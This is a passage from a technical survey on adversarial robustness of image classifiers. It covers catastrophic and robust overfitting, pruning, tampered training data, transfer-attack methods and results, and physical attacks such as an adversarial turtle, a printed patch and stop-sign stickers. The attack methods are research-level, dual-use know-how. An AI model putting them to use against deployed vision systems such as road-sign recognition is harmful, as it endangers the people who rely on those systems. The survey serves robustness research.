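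In Mehouachi and Jabari's training runs, the participation ratio dropped sharply and the gradient grew as the collapse began. This timing alone doesn't establish a cause, since some other change in the network could explain both. They got stronger evidence by replacing the L∞ limit on the training attack with an Lp limit, where p is finite. The attack step then moves values with large gradients further than values with small ones. The network could still collapse when p was 32 or more, while a lower p prevented the collapse but gave less robustness. The adaptive method in the table therefore chooses p separately for each image and lowers it when the gradient is concentrated.

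A lower p also makes the training attack weaker. If the gradient is evenly spread and p is 32, a budget of eight levels moves each CIFAR-10 value by only about 6.2 levels. The table shows that smaller budgets avoid the collapse even with ordinary FGSM, so part of the benefit of lowering p could come from smaller perturbations.

### How well the cures work

Most other fixes try to make the single step more informative. One adds random noise to the image before the step, which helps at 8/255 but fails at 12/255. A variant, N-FGSM, uses stronger noise and does not clip the result back into the budget. Models trained with it kept 41.65% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 22.50% at 16/255. GradAlign penalises differences in direction between the gradient at the image and the gradient at a random point nearby, which keeps the loss closer to linear. Computing the extra gradient makes training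 much slower.

Mehouachi and Jabari also tested their adaptive method under the protocol of FastAT, a 2026 benchmark that trains every method on the same ResNet-18. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the method reached 46.77% AutoAttack accuracy and took 1.02 times as long as FGSM training. With a noisy start and a penalty on changes in the class scores, it reached 49.62% and took 1.42 times as long as FGSM training. Multi-step PGD training, with the network's weights averaged over training, reached 50.49% and took 3.52 times as long. One-step training can therefore come within one percentage point of multi-step training if it does not collapse.

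That condition can depend on chance. When Mehouachi and Jabari combined ordinary FGSM with the same noisy start and penalty, two of three runs finished normally and averaged 49.34% accuracy under AutoAttack. In the third, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 47% to 16% at epoch 37 (an epoch is one pass through the training images). Their own method collapsed late in training on CIFAR-100 when they kept the setting chosen for CIFAR-10. It still scored 24.27% because the benchmark tests the best version saved during training, and that version came from before the collapse.

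Starting from a hardened network also makes one-step training more stable. Zhao and Bagchi fine-tuned an adversarially pretrained Swin transformer and saw no catastrophic overfitting at budgets of 4/255 or 8/255. Averaged across their datasets, robust accuracy after FGSM fine-tuning was only 0.39 and 1.39 points lower than after PGD fine-tuning. Random starts and GradAlign did not improve results further. A ResNet-50 that they trained from scratch with FGSM at 8/255 ended with almost no accuracy against PGD. The two networks differ in design as well as in starting weights, but Zhao and Bagchi cite other work in which transformers trained from scratch also collapsed.

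When Zhao and Bagchi fine-tuned every weight, catastrophic overfitting became a problem at 16/255, but when they fine-tuned only the final layer, it did not occur even at 32/255. They suggest that freezing most of the weights limits how much the features can change, which agrees with Shafahi and colleagues' finding that retraining the last layers preserves robustness. At 32/255, the FGSM-trained network had only half the robust accuracy of the PGD-trained one, but its accuracy stayed steady during training, so Zhao and Bagchi attribute the gap to the weaker training attack.

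### Robust overfitting

Robustness can also decline gradually through robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on new images falls as adversarial training continues, even though the loss on the training images keeps improving. Rice, Wong and Kolter described the effect in 2020. Mehouachi and Jabari saw it when they extended training with their adaptive method from 30 epochs to 200 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where robust accuracy fell slightly, without a sudden collapse.

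A developer can limit the loss of robustness by testing the network against PGD during training and keeping the best version, as the FastAT protocol does. Averaging the weights may also help. In the FastAT results, plain PGD training gave 44.33% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10, about six points less than PGD training with averaging. On CIFAR-100, averaging raised AutoAttack accuracy from 21.44% to 26.90%. These gains are consistent with averaging smoothing out harmful changes late in training, but the comparison does not separate a reduction in robust overfitting from other effects of averaging. The network trained without averaging had higher clean accuracy on both datasets, by 3.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on CIFAR-100.

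### Compression

Developers compress networks so that they need less memory and run faster. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, studied structured compression, which removes whole neurons or filters or replaces a weight matrix with one of lower rank. This kind of compression works best when a few parts of each layer contribute most of its output. Barsbey and colleagues argue that this concentration also creates sensitive directions, along which a small change to the input causes a large change inside the network.

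The effect is easiest to see in a single weight matrix, whose singular values are the factors by which it stretches inputs in different directions. Suppose one matrix has singular values 5, 5, 5 and 5, and another has 9.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8. Both have almost exactly the same total size, 10, measured as the root of the summed squares. The second is easy to compress, because dropping its three small values changes it little. But an attacker who perturbs the input along its strongest direction changes the output by 9.9 times the size of the perturbation, compared with at most 5 times for the first matrix.

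Barsbey and colleagues confirmed the pattern in a small network trained on MNIST. As they pushed its weights towards a few dominant directions, adversarial perturbations lined up more closely with those directions and caused larger relative changes in its internal features. ResNet-18 networks hardened by adversarial training were more robust overall, but they too lost robust accuracy as the researchers made them more compressible.

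They then pruned two adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks, one of which they had also trained to be compressible. The ordinary hardened network lost clean and robust accuracy quickly as pruning increased, while the compressible one kept considerably more of both. But no pruned network matched the clean or robust accuracy of the ordinary hardened network before pruning.

Developers often fine-tune a network after pruning it to recover lost accuracy. When Barsbey and colleagues pruned and fine-tuned a hardened ResNet-18, its robust accuracy fell much faster than its clean accuracy as they pruned more of the network. This also happened when they fine-tuned with adversarial examples, so fine-tuning on ordinary images cannot be the only cause of the loss in this experiment.

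Two changes to the pruning procedure helped. The first sets an allowed approximation error for each layer, instead of removing the same share of filters from every layer. The second discourages large differences in size among the most important filters during training. Some kinds of sparsity may even help. Shrinking individual weights partly offset the harm from concentrating the weights in a few neurons under L∞ attacks, but it did not help low-rank networks under L2 attacks. The L∞ result fits the dual-norm formula, in which the damage from an L∞ attack grows with the sum of the weights' absolute values.

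### Tampered training data

Adversarial training can also fail when someone has tampered with the training images. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) studied an attacker who slightly alters the training images but leaves their labels correct, aiming to make the trained network easy to fool later. The developer then runs adversarial training as usual. Both the tampering and the attack used in adversarial training had an L∞ budget of 8/255.

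On CIFAR-10, the tampering lowered a ResNet-18's AutoAttack accuracy from 46.99% to 35.44% and raised its clean accuracy from 82.17% to 88.07%. Four earlier methods of tampering, designed to reduce clean accuracy instead, left AutoAttack accuracy between 44.79% and 47.25%. The altered images also weakened five other network designs.

The model of Tsipras and colleagues shows how a hardened classifier can lose its robustness. The weak features in their model have a mean of 0.042 in the direction of the correct class. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.084 normally makes a classifier ignore these features, because an attack of that size reverses the sign of their mean.

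Suppose someone shifts the weak features in the training data by 0.084 towards the correct class. Their mean becomes 0.126, and the training attack can lower it only to 0.042. The features still help during training, so the classifier keeps using them. But the test images have not changed, so an attacker can still reverse the features there.

A training budget of 0.126 would cancel the advantage. Tao and colleagues prove that in this model the developer needs a budget equal to the tampering budget plus the original mean of the weak features. They also prove that if the tampering budget is ε, a training budget of 2ε is enough for any data. The tampering moves each training image by at most ε, and a later attack moves the original image by at most ε, so the attacked image is at most 2ε from the tampered one.

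The best training budget for CIFAR-10 was 14/255, which gave 48.63% AutoAttack accuracy on the tampered data but lowered clean accuracy to 80.00%. Common ways of varying the training images, such as blurring or partly masking them, worked less well.

In the main experiments, the attacker can alter every training image. The effect shrinks when some are clean. With 10% clean images, accuracy under 20-step PGD was 41.51%, compared with 50.63% when all the images were clean. With 40% clean images it was 46.98%, and with 80% it was 50.56%. A developer might notice the tampering by training a standard network on the same images, since its clean accuracy dropped from 94.23% to 75.92%. The hardened network's clean accuracy went up, so checking it would not reveal the tampering.

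### Clean accuracy does not reveal the loss

All of these routes can remove robustness without an obvious drop in clean accuracy. The pairs below come from further experiments in the same studies. SVHN is a dataset of house-number photographs.

| What changed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning between halves of CIFAR-100, feature penalty λ cut from 0.1 to 0.001 | 55.14% → 73.30% | 17.26% → 1.92% |
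| FGSM training on ImageNet, budget raised from 4/255 to 6/255 | 48.50% → 48.55% | 25.86% → 0.08% |
| FGSM training with a random start on SVHN, budget raised from 4/255 to 6/255 | 95.07% → 95.16% | 71.25% → 0.00% |
| Fine-tuning a Swin transformer on SVHN, with strong pressure to use fewer neurons | 88.9% → 87.5% | 38.4% → 8.3% |
| Adversarial training on SVHN, with tampered images | 93.95% → 96.06% | 50.50% → 35.43% |

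In the second and third rows, the test budget rose along with the training budget. This explains some of the fall but not most of it, because other one-step methods kept 16% to 20% robust accuracy on ImageNet and 52% to 64% on SVHN at 6/255. The Swin transformer in the fourth row had only standard pretraining, so that row shows a loss of the modest robustness it had at a small budget. Clean accuracy rose in the other four rows, as would be expected if the networks had come to use more non-robust features, which help on unaltered images. An unexpected rise in clean accuracy is therefore a good reason to run the attacks again.

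Testing robustness with too small a perturbation budget can also hide most of the loss. Barsbey and colleagues trained vision transformers with different proportions of adversarial examples. Reducing the proportion from a half to a tenth lowered accuracy from 51.0% to 47.9% at an L∞ budget of 2/255, but from 17.9% to 3.2% at 8/255.

### Exposure to other types of attack

None of the experiments above tested a network against rotations, smooth displacements, recolouring or patches before and after it lost its hardening. Shafahi, Tao, Zhao and their colleagues measured the loss of robustness with L∞ attacks. Barsbey and colleagues ran the widest set of tests, including L2 attacks, Square Attack, AutoAttack and universal perturbations. They found that compressibility did the same harm under all of them, but most of those tests used networks with ordinary training.

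The claim that a network becomes open to many types of attack when it loses its hardening is therefore an inference from the side-by-side tests, in which standard networks had almost no accuracy under any of the attacks. The inference is reasonable when ordinary fine-tuning has largely replaced a hardened network's features, because the network is then much like a standard one. The inference is weaker when some robustness remains. For example, the network trained on tampered CIFAR-10 images still classified 35.44% of images correctly under AutoAttack, and it may have kept some protection against other attacks.

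A network that has collapsed through catastrophic overfitting scores 0.00% under AutoAttack, as a standard network does, but it still resists one-step attacks such as FGSM, which easily fool a standard network. An evaluator who used only FGSM would therefore mistake it for a robust model. Its training has also left it with an unusual loss surface, so results for standard networks may not apply to it.

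Mehouachi and Jabari ran one test in another norm, using an L2 version of PGD. Accuracy was about the same whichever norm they used in training, including norms that led to a collapse under L∞ attacks. This could mean that the collapse leaves L2 robustness intact. But the stated budget for these runs is 8/255, and if it also applied to the L2 attack, that attack was very weak. Its budget was about a sixteenth of the 0.5 that researchers normally use for L2 attacks on CIFAR-10, and it could make only changes that the L∞ budget already allowed.

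## Experiments that carry attacks from one model to another

An attacker who cannot query the target model can still make adversarial examples on a different model and hope they also fool the target. The attacker needs only a source model, and anyone can download standard image classifiers with their weights. A model that loses its hardening might become an easier target for examples made on other models. It might also become a better source of examples that fool other models, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

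### Running and scoring a transfer experiment

Researchers choose a source model, a target model and a set of test images, and run a white-box attack on the source within a stated budget. They then give the altered images to the target, resizing them if necessary, and record its labels.

The simplest score is the share of altered images that the target misclassifies. This includes images that the target would have misclassified without the attack. Hardening usually lowers clean accuracy, so the score makes hardened targets look weaker than they are. Suppose two targets each misclassify 45% of the altered images. If the first has 80% clean accuracy and the second 60%, the attack lowered the first's accuracy by 25 percentage points and the second's by only 5.

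*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) avoids most of this problem by counting an attack as successful only when it changes the target's prediction. Targeted tests also largely avoid it, because the target must return the specific wrong class the attacker chose, which rarely happens by accident.

### Methods that raise the success rate

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and ran them under shared settings. They used 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, an L∞ budget of 16/255 and, in most tests, a standard ResNet-50 as the source. That budget is four times the one RobustBench uses for ImageNet.

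Taking more attack steps on the source model can make transfer worse. The basic iterative method fooled the source model on 99.6% of images but VGG-16 on only 36.5%, while a single FGSM step fooled VGG-16 on 54.6%. The extra steps fit the perturbation to details of the source model that VGG-16 lacks. Most methods for improving transfer try to prevent this overfitting.

**Momentum** keeps a running total of past gradients, so that one unusual gradient doesn't reverse the direction of the search:

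gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + (input gradient) / ‖input gradient‖₁

The attacker then steps along the sign of gₜ₊₁. Suppose μ is 1 and the scaled gradients for one colour value are 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1 over three steps. The running totals are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, so the attacker raises the value each time, whereas the basic method would lower it at the third step.

**Varied inputs** serve a similar purpose. Before computing each gradient, the attacker randomly resizes the image and pads it back to its original size. This favors perturbations that work at more than one alignment of the pixels. Other versions rotate parts of the image or mix in a faint copy of another photograph.

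**Integrated gradients** replace the gradient at one image with an average over a path that leads from a blank image to the real one. With a black starting image and s steps, the result for colour value i is:

IGᵢ = xᵢ × the average of ∂f/∂xᵢ over the images (1/s)·x, (2/s)·x, …, x

Here f is the network's output. Colour values are never negative, so multiplying by xᵢ does not change the sign, and the attack largely amounts to averaging the gradient over darker copies of the image. An older method that averages over darker copies directly performs almost identically, and both have an average success rate of 47.9% in Wang and colleagues' benchmark.

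An **ensemble attack** targets several source models at once by averaging their probabilities, raw scores or losses. The perturbation then has to work on all of them, so it depends less on the peculiarities of any one model.

The table gives the percentage of altered images that each network misclassified. The last row gives the results for OPS, the strongest attack in the benchmark, which applies random transformations and perturbations while computing the gradient.

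| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | Mean of four vision transformers | Hardened network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 16.0 | 40.0 |
| Basic iterative method | 99.6 | 36.5 | 12.3 | 39.7 |
| Momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 22.8 | 40.6 |
| Momentum and integrated gradients | 100.0 | 69.0 | 38.5 | 41.2 |
| Momentum and varied inputs | 98.7 | 71.0 | 40.5 | 41.4 |
| Momentum and four source models | 99.4 | also a source | 54.4 | 43.4 |
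| OPS | 99.8 | 98.8 | 94.8 | 60.9 |

The hardened network's scores barely change until the last row. The lowest score any attack recorded against it was 38.4%, so errors on clean images probably account for most of each figure near 40%. The targeted tests support this reading, since all but one of the attacks made the hardened network return the chosen class on at most 0.3% of images. The exception was again OPS, at 45.2%, so a standard source can produce examples that fool a hardened target, at least at this large budget.

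Newer methods also try to make a perturbation work on models that differ slightly from the source. *Consensus-Robust Transfer Attacks via Parameter and Representation Perturbations* (Li, Li et al., 2025) attributes failed transfer to differences in the models' decision boundaries and internal features, and searches for perturbations that stay effective when both vary.

### Unfair comparisons

Many published improvements disappear when the attacks run under equal conditions. Wang and colleagues found that variance tuning, an older method that corrects each gradient using gradients at nearby points, had an average success rate of 52.7%, compared with 36.3% for AI-FGTM and 39.9% for AdaMSI-FGM, both later methods. When other researchers tested attacks that vary the input, they had compared them only with attacks that don't, even though varying the input usually helps.

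Differences in computation also make comparisons unfair. An attack that averages 20 gradients at each of ten steps needs 200 gradients, compared with ten for plain momentum, yet many papers report only success rates. Some researchers test perturbed images in floating-point form, although an attacker would usually have to save them as files, which rounds every colour value to a whole level. Results also depend on which weights are downloaded, because newer weights for the common ResNets were trained with stronger data augmentation and are somewhat more robust.

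The benchmark's averages also need careful reading because they include the source model, on which almost every attack succeeds, and the ensemble averages include four source models. Only the columns for networks outside the ensemble allow a fair comparison between ensemble and single-source attacks. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (2025), which tests 23 attacks against 11 defences, also concludes that earlier work lacked a systematic evaluation.

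### Training on relabelled adversarial examples

Ilyas and colleagues explain transfer by non-robust features, the patterns that help predict a label but that a small perturbation can reverse. Two networks trained on similar data are likely to learn some of the same patterns, so a perturbation that reverses them in one should affect the other. To show that adversarial perturbations contain such patterns, they built a training set in which almost every label looks wrong:

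1. Train a standard ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, choose a new class t. Use projected gradient descent with an L2 budget of 0.5 to make the network classify the image as t.
3. Store the altered image with the label t. A picture that plainly shows a dog might now have the label "cat".
4. Train a new network on these images in the ordinary way, and test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

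They repeated the test with an L2 budget of 3 on a version of ImageNet with nine animal classes. The table gives accuracy on the unaltered test images.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Nine-class ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, each class changed to the next | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 11% on the nine-class set. The new networks therefore learned something from the perturbations that also holds in ordinary photographs.

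The last row is the stricter test. If every dog has the label of the next class on the list, a network that learned from the visible animal would give the wrong answer on every clean photograph. The CIFAR-10 network classified 43.7% of them correctly and gave the shifted label on only 16.2%. When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations on a hardened network, the new network classified only 5.8% correctly and gave the shifted label on 65.5%. Those perturbations evidently contained few non-robust features for the new network to learn, so it relied on the visible animals.

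They then trained five architectures on the images with shifted labels. The better an architecture then classified clean photographs, the more often adversarial examples made on the original ResNet-50 fooled a standard network of that architecture. The same held for targeted attacks. Their explanation predicts this pattern, but five architectures are a small sample. An architecture might also learn well from ResNet-50's perturbations and be easily fooled by them because it resembles ResNet-50 in other ways.

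### Objections to the feature explanation

Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial perturbations that do not transfer between models and from which a new network cannot learn to classify. So some adversarial examples do not depend on useful features of the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that non-robust features are one cause of vulnerability. They also see the result as support for their account of transfer, since the perturbations that failed to transfer were useless for learning.

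Gabriel Goh objected that the perturbations might slightly strengthen robust features of the new class, which would let a network learn from those instead. Goh measured a small effect of this kind for randomly chosen labels, but it can't explain the 43.7%, because under the shifted labels the robust features point to the wrong class.

The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) repeated the CIFAR-10 construction in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* and obtained 46.8% accuracy with random labels and 21.9% with shifted ones. Both are above the 10% expected from guessing but well below the original figures.

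Springer's team also asked whether non-robust features respond to accidental regularities of a dataset or to small parts of meaningful patterns, such as the texture of a dog's nose. The team made test images in which, as far as possible, only a hardened network's features remained informative. Networks trained on shifted labels scored 21.8% to 24.4% on the nine-class ImageNet versions, about twice what guessing would give. Since robust features could only have lowered these scores, some non-robust features must overlap with the meaningful patterns. On CIFAR-10 the scores were only slightly better than guessing, at 11.1% to 14.3%.

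### Slightly hardened source models

If transfer depends on shared features, the best source for attacks should be the model whose features other models share most. In the same paper, Springer and colleagues gave a standard CIFAR-10 network test images that contained only the features of another network. The standard network classified 58.3% of them correctly when the other network was standard, and 79.9% when the other network had been slightly hardened, against L2 changes of 1/16. With hardening against L2 changes of 1, accuracy fell to 56.3%. Slight hardening therefore seems to make a network rely more on widely shared features.

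Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, tested how this affects attacks on ImageNet networks. They made targeted adversarial examples on ResNet-50 networks hardened to different L2 limits. The attack used momentum, varied inputs and 300 steps, and kept changes to each image within an L∞ limit of 16/255. The table shows how often each standard target network returned the attacker's chosen class.

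| Target | Standard source | Source hardened to L2 0.1 | Source hardened to L2 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ResNet-50 v2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP (trained on images with captions) | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

Success rates fell as the L2 budget used in hardening increased beyond 1. The best source model for attacking convolutional networks is only slightly hardened, with a training budget of 0.1. A full L∞ perturbation of 16/255 on a 224 by 224 image has an L2 length of about 24, more than 200 times that budget.

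To test whether the attacks changed the same features in both networks, Springer and colleagues altered one image until the source's last feature layer responded much as it did to another image. They compared the target's features for the two images by cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction. With VGG-16 as the target, the similarity was 0.33 for a standard source, 0.53 for one hardened to 0.1, and 0.33 for one hardened to 5. For ViT, the figures were 0.07, 0.20 and 0.09. The attack results rose and fell in the same way, so shared features are a plausible cause. But every source was a ResNet-50, so the best amount of hardening may differ for other designs.

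Adversarial examples made on a standard source model, however, did not transfer to networks hardened to an L2 budget of 3. Attacks on these networks succeeded substantially more often as the source model became more robust.

### All four combinations of standard and hardened models

In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) compared standard and hardened versions of four small architectures as sources and eight larger ones as targets. They attacked 2,000 ImageNet photographs with momentum and integrated gradients at an L∞ budget of 16/255, and reported the targets' average accuracy, so a lower figure means better transfer.

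| Source → target | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack | Points lost | Share of clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard → standard | 78.3% | 32.88% | 45.4 | 58% |
| Standard → hardened | 64.3% | 48.09% | 16.2 | 25% |
| Hardened → standard | 78.3% | 26.58% | 51.7 | 66% |
| Hardened → hardened | 64.3% | 13.16% | 51.2 | 80% |

Awad and colleagues emphasise the 13.16% accuracy and conclude that hardened models are especially vulnerable to each other. That figure is low partly because the hardened targets had lower clean accuracy. Attacks from hardened sources lowered the accuracy of standard and hardened targets by almost the same number of percentage points, although the hardened targets lost a larger share of their clean accuracy.

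The advantage of hardened sources against standard targets is also modest, at 6.3 points on average. Hardening made all four architectures better sources, but the choice of architecture mattered more. The figures below are the average accuracy of the eight standard targets.

| Source architecture | Standard source | Hardened source |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 22.8% | 19.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 28.5% | 23.6% |
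| MobileNetV2 | 40.0% | 28.2% |
| ViT-Tiny | 40.2% | 34.9% |

Adversarial examples made on a standard EfficientNet-B0 transferred better than those made on three of the four hardened models. Hardening the source model could also reduce transfer within a family of designs. Examples made on the standard EfficientNet-B0 reduced the larger EfficientNet-B7's accuracy to 14.35%, while those made on the hardened version reduced it only to 22.90%. Hardening also reduced transfer within the DenseNet and ViT families.

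Awad and colleagues tested weakly hardened models far outside their training budget, so the results don't show that hardened models are open to each other's examples within that budget. The hardened models were trained against L∞ changes of only 2/255 and attacked with changes eight times as large. Under a direct 20-step PGD attack at 4/255, the four hardened source models kept between 7% and 14% accuracy.

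The team also trained all the hardened models with one method, free adversarial training, which saves time by updating the weights and the perturbation from the same backward pass. It used little or no data augmentation for the hardened convolutional networks, and it downloaded the standard models with their published weights. The hardened models may therefore resemble each other partly because they share a training recipe. A fairer control would be standard models trained with the same recipe, and a broader test would include other kinds of adversarial training.

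### Strongly hardened sources at a smaller budget

The advantage against standard targets reverses with stronger hardening and a budget of 4/255. Djilani and colleagues compared standard and hardened sources on ImageNet, using the same WideResNet design for both in the single-source attacks. Against a standard ResNet-50, attacks from standard sources succeeded more often, by an average of 35.19 percentage points. One attack, which randomly varies the source's internal connections, succeeded on 49.36% of images with a standard source and 17.95% with a hardened one.

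Hardened sources outperformed standard ones by an average of 6.42 points against hardened targets. The same attack on a strongly hardened Swin-L, a large vision transformer, succeeded on 8.16% of images with a hardened source and 0.53% with a standard one. Even the higher rate is low compared with the 80% loss in the study by Awad and colleagues.

Djilani and colleagues also measured the angle between the models' input gradients on 1,000 images. The gradients of hardened targets were closer in direction to those of hardened sources than to those of standard sources, even when the architectures differed greatly. A perturbation that follows the source's gradient therefore raises a hardened target's loss more if the source is hardened too.

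### Shared and model-specific features

These results can be consistent if networks use some non-robust features that many models share and others that are specific to one model. For example, suppose the source and target are both standard linear models. The source gives a weight of 1 to a robust pattern, 3 to a non-robust pattern that other models also use, and 4 to a non-robust pattern that only it uses. The target gives the same weights to the first two patterns and a weight of 4 to a different pattern that only it uses.

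An attacker with an L2 budget of 1 moves directly against the source's weights. This lowers the target's score by the dot product of the two models' weights, divided by the L2 length of the source's weights. For two standard models, the drop is (1 × 1 + 3 × 3) / √(1 + 9 + 16), or about 1.96. Slight hardening removes the source's own pattern, and strong hardening also removes the shared non-robust one.

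| Source | Fall in a standard target's score | Fall in a strongly hardened target's score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.96 | 0.20 |
| Slightly hardened | 3.16 | 0.32 |
| Strongly hardened | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The slightly hardened source is the best one for attacking a standard target because none of its budget goes to a pattern that has no effect on the target. The strongly hardened source is the worst because it no longer uses the non-robust pattern to which the target is most sensitive. Against a strongly hardened target, more hardening always makes the source better. The weights are invented, but Springer and colleagues found the same relationship in their ImageNet experiments, and it agrees with Djilani and colleagues' results for strong hardening.

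The example also explains the gains Awad and colleagues found against standard targets, if their models count as slightly hardened. The large perturbations they allowed may have helped too, since a large enough perturbation can change even the robust pattern. The exceptions within a model family fit the example if related designs learn many of the same model-specific patterns. Attacks made on a standard source would then work well on its larger relative, and hardening would remove some of the patterns the two models share.

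This account also removes an apparent conflict over standard models. Ilyas and colleagues found that standard networks learn common non-robust features, while Springer and colleagues found little overall similarity between standard networks' features. A few shared, fragile features could be enough to change a label even if most of the others differ. Producing a particular wrong class probably requires more shared features, which would explain why targeted examples from standard source models transfer so poorly. Nakkiran's perturbations would use only model-specific patterns. No one has yet sorted a network's features into these groups and attacked each separately, so the account remains a hypothesis.

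### The effect of losing hardening

The evidence is clearest when the model without hardening is the target. When Djilani and colleagues made adversarial examples on a standard model at a budget of 4/255, eight of nine transfer attacks succeeded on more than 40% of images against a standard ResNet-50, while none exceeded 3% against a hardened one. Awad and colleagues found a smaller difference in the same direction at a larger budget. A model that loses its hardening should therefore become open to examples made on ordinary public models, which an attacker can make without the target's weights or any queries to it. This is an inference from separately trained models, since neither study tested the same model before and after it lost its hardening.

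A model may be open to more transfer attacks even if only part of it is unhardened. Djilani and colleagues tested a defence that combines the outputs of a hardened network and a standard one. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 58.50%, among the highest of the defences they tested, yet several transfer attacks fooled it more often than they fooled much older networks with plain adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suggest that examples made on standard source models worked against the defence's standard network.

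A model that loses its hardening can become a better or worse source of attacks on other models, depending on how strongly it was hardened. In the linear example, a slightly hardened model becomes a worse source against every target. A strongly hardened model becomes a better source against standard targets and a worse one against hardened targets. The attacker gains little in either case, because the resulting model resembles the standard models that anyone can already download.

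An attack called LGV comes close to testing this directly. Before making any adversarial examples, it trains the source model further at a high learning rate, which Djilani and colleagues suspect weakens a hardened source's robustness. LGV examples made on a hardened source fooled the standard ResNet-50 on 81.34% of images, far more than with most other attacks. Those made on an unhardened source still did better, at 87.39%.

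## Tests on physical objects and deployed systems

In a digital experiment, the attacker supplies the image directly to the classifier. An attacker who alters a real object has less control over the input, because the printer, the weather and the camera can all alter the chosen colours before they reach the network. However, physical changes, such as stickers on a road sign, don't have to stay within a mathematical norm bound.

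Ordinary camera conditions can change pixel values by much more than a typical adversarial perturbation does. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) allowed for changes in brightness of up to 0.15 on the 0–1 scale, printing errors of the same size in each colour channel, and camera noise. A shift of 0.15 is about 38 levels on the 0–255 scale, while the usual L∞ limit for ImageNet is four. Kurakin and colleagues had shown in 2016 that FGSM examples could still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed, but they took the photographs almost straight on and used printed markers to crop and straighten them. When other researchers varied the viewpoint, ordinary adversarial examples often stopped working.

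### Optimising over random transformations

Athalye's team solved this with expectation over transformation, the averaging technique that attackers also use against randomised defences. The attacker looks for one altered image or surface x′ that works on average over many random views:

maximise the average over t of [ log P(target class | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

Here t is a random transformation, such as a rotation, a change of lighting or a rendering of a 3D object from some angle. d is the distance between the original and altered versions as the camera would see them, measured on a colour scale that roughly matches human vision, and λ sets how heavily the attack penalises visible change. At each step, the algorithm draws a new batch of transformations, averages the gradient over them and adjusts x′.

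Averaging over camera positions removes patterns that work only at one alignment. Suppose a linear score adds every odd-numbered pixel in a row and subtracts every even-numbered one. Raising the odd pixels and lowering the even ones increases the score, but if the camera moves by one pixel, the same pattern lowers the score by an equal amount. The average gain over the two positions is zero, so the algorithm favours broader patterns that still work after the shift.

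Athalye and colleagues first tested the method digitally on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each under 1,000 random combinations of scaling, rotation, shifting, brightness and noise. A standard Inception v3 network assigned the attacker's chosen class in 96.4% of cases on average. For 3D objects rendered from any angle, the figure was 83.4%, and the colour change per pixel was about a hundred times as large. An attacker who wants an object to fool the classifier from more viewpoints generally has to alter it more.

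### The turtle, the patch and the stop sign

The team then 3D-printed an adversarial turtle and an adversarial baseball and took 100 photographs of each while walking around it. Inception v3 classified the turtle as a rifle in 82% of the photographs, as another wrong class in 16%, and correctly in only 2%. It classified the baseball as an espresso in 59% and correctly in 10%. It classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time, so printing alone did not cause the errors. Many of the other wrong answers were close to the target, such as "revolver" instead of "rifle" for the turtle, so counting only the exact target understates how well the attack worked.

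*Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) dropped the distance penalty and aimed for a single printed patch that would work in scenes the attacker had never seen. In a demonstration, VGG-16 labelled a photograph of a table a banana with 97% confidence, and a toaster with 99% confidence once the patch was on the table. The paper reports success rates only for digitally inserted patches, not for the printed one. The patch also had some effect on a phone app whose model had not been used to design it, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

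Brown and colleagues also questioned the assumption that an attack must be hard to see. Many models run without anyone checking each input, and a person who notices a patch may take it for art. This is a reason to test defences against large, local changes, although they did not test the patch on a hardened network.

The stop-sign experiment came closest to realistic use. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) restricted the change to sticker-shaped areas on the sign and penalised colours a printer could not reproduce. They averaged over real photographs of signs as well as simulated transformations, because a simulation can miss physical effects. They photographed the altered sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, then filmed it from a car approaching at up to 20 miles an hour. They counted an attack as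 successful only if the network classified the unaltered sign correctly under the same conditions.

| Altered object | Target network | Test | Attacker's class returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | Inception v3 | 100 photographs | 82% |
| Baseball | Inception v3 | 100 photographs | 59% |
| Stop sign with abstract stickers | US road-sign network | 15 fixed positions | 100% |
| Stop sign with abstract stickers | US road-sign network | video from a moving car | 84.8% |
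| Stop sign with abstract stickers | German road-sign network | 15 fixed positions | 80% |
| Stop sign with abstract stickers | German road-sign network | video from a moving car | 87.5% |
| Table with printed patch | VGG-16 | one demonstration | no rate given |

Some of the successes behind the 100% figure were narrow. At five feet and an angle of 45°, the US network gave "speed limit 45" a probability of 0.37 and "stop" 0.31. The team had also cropped every image by hand to match the pictures used in designing the stickers. With partly random cropping, the average success rate fell to 70% on the US network and 60% on the German one, though the US network still gave some wrong answer 90% of the time and the German one 100%.

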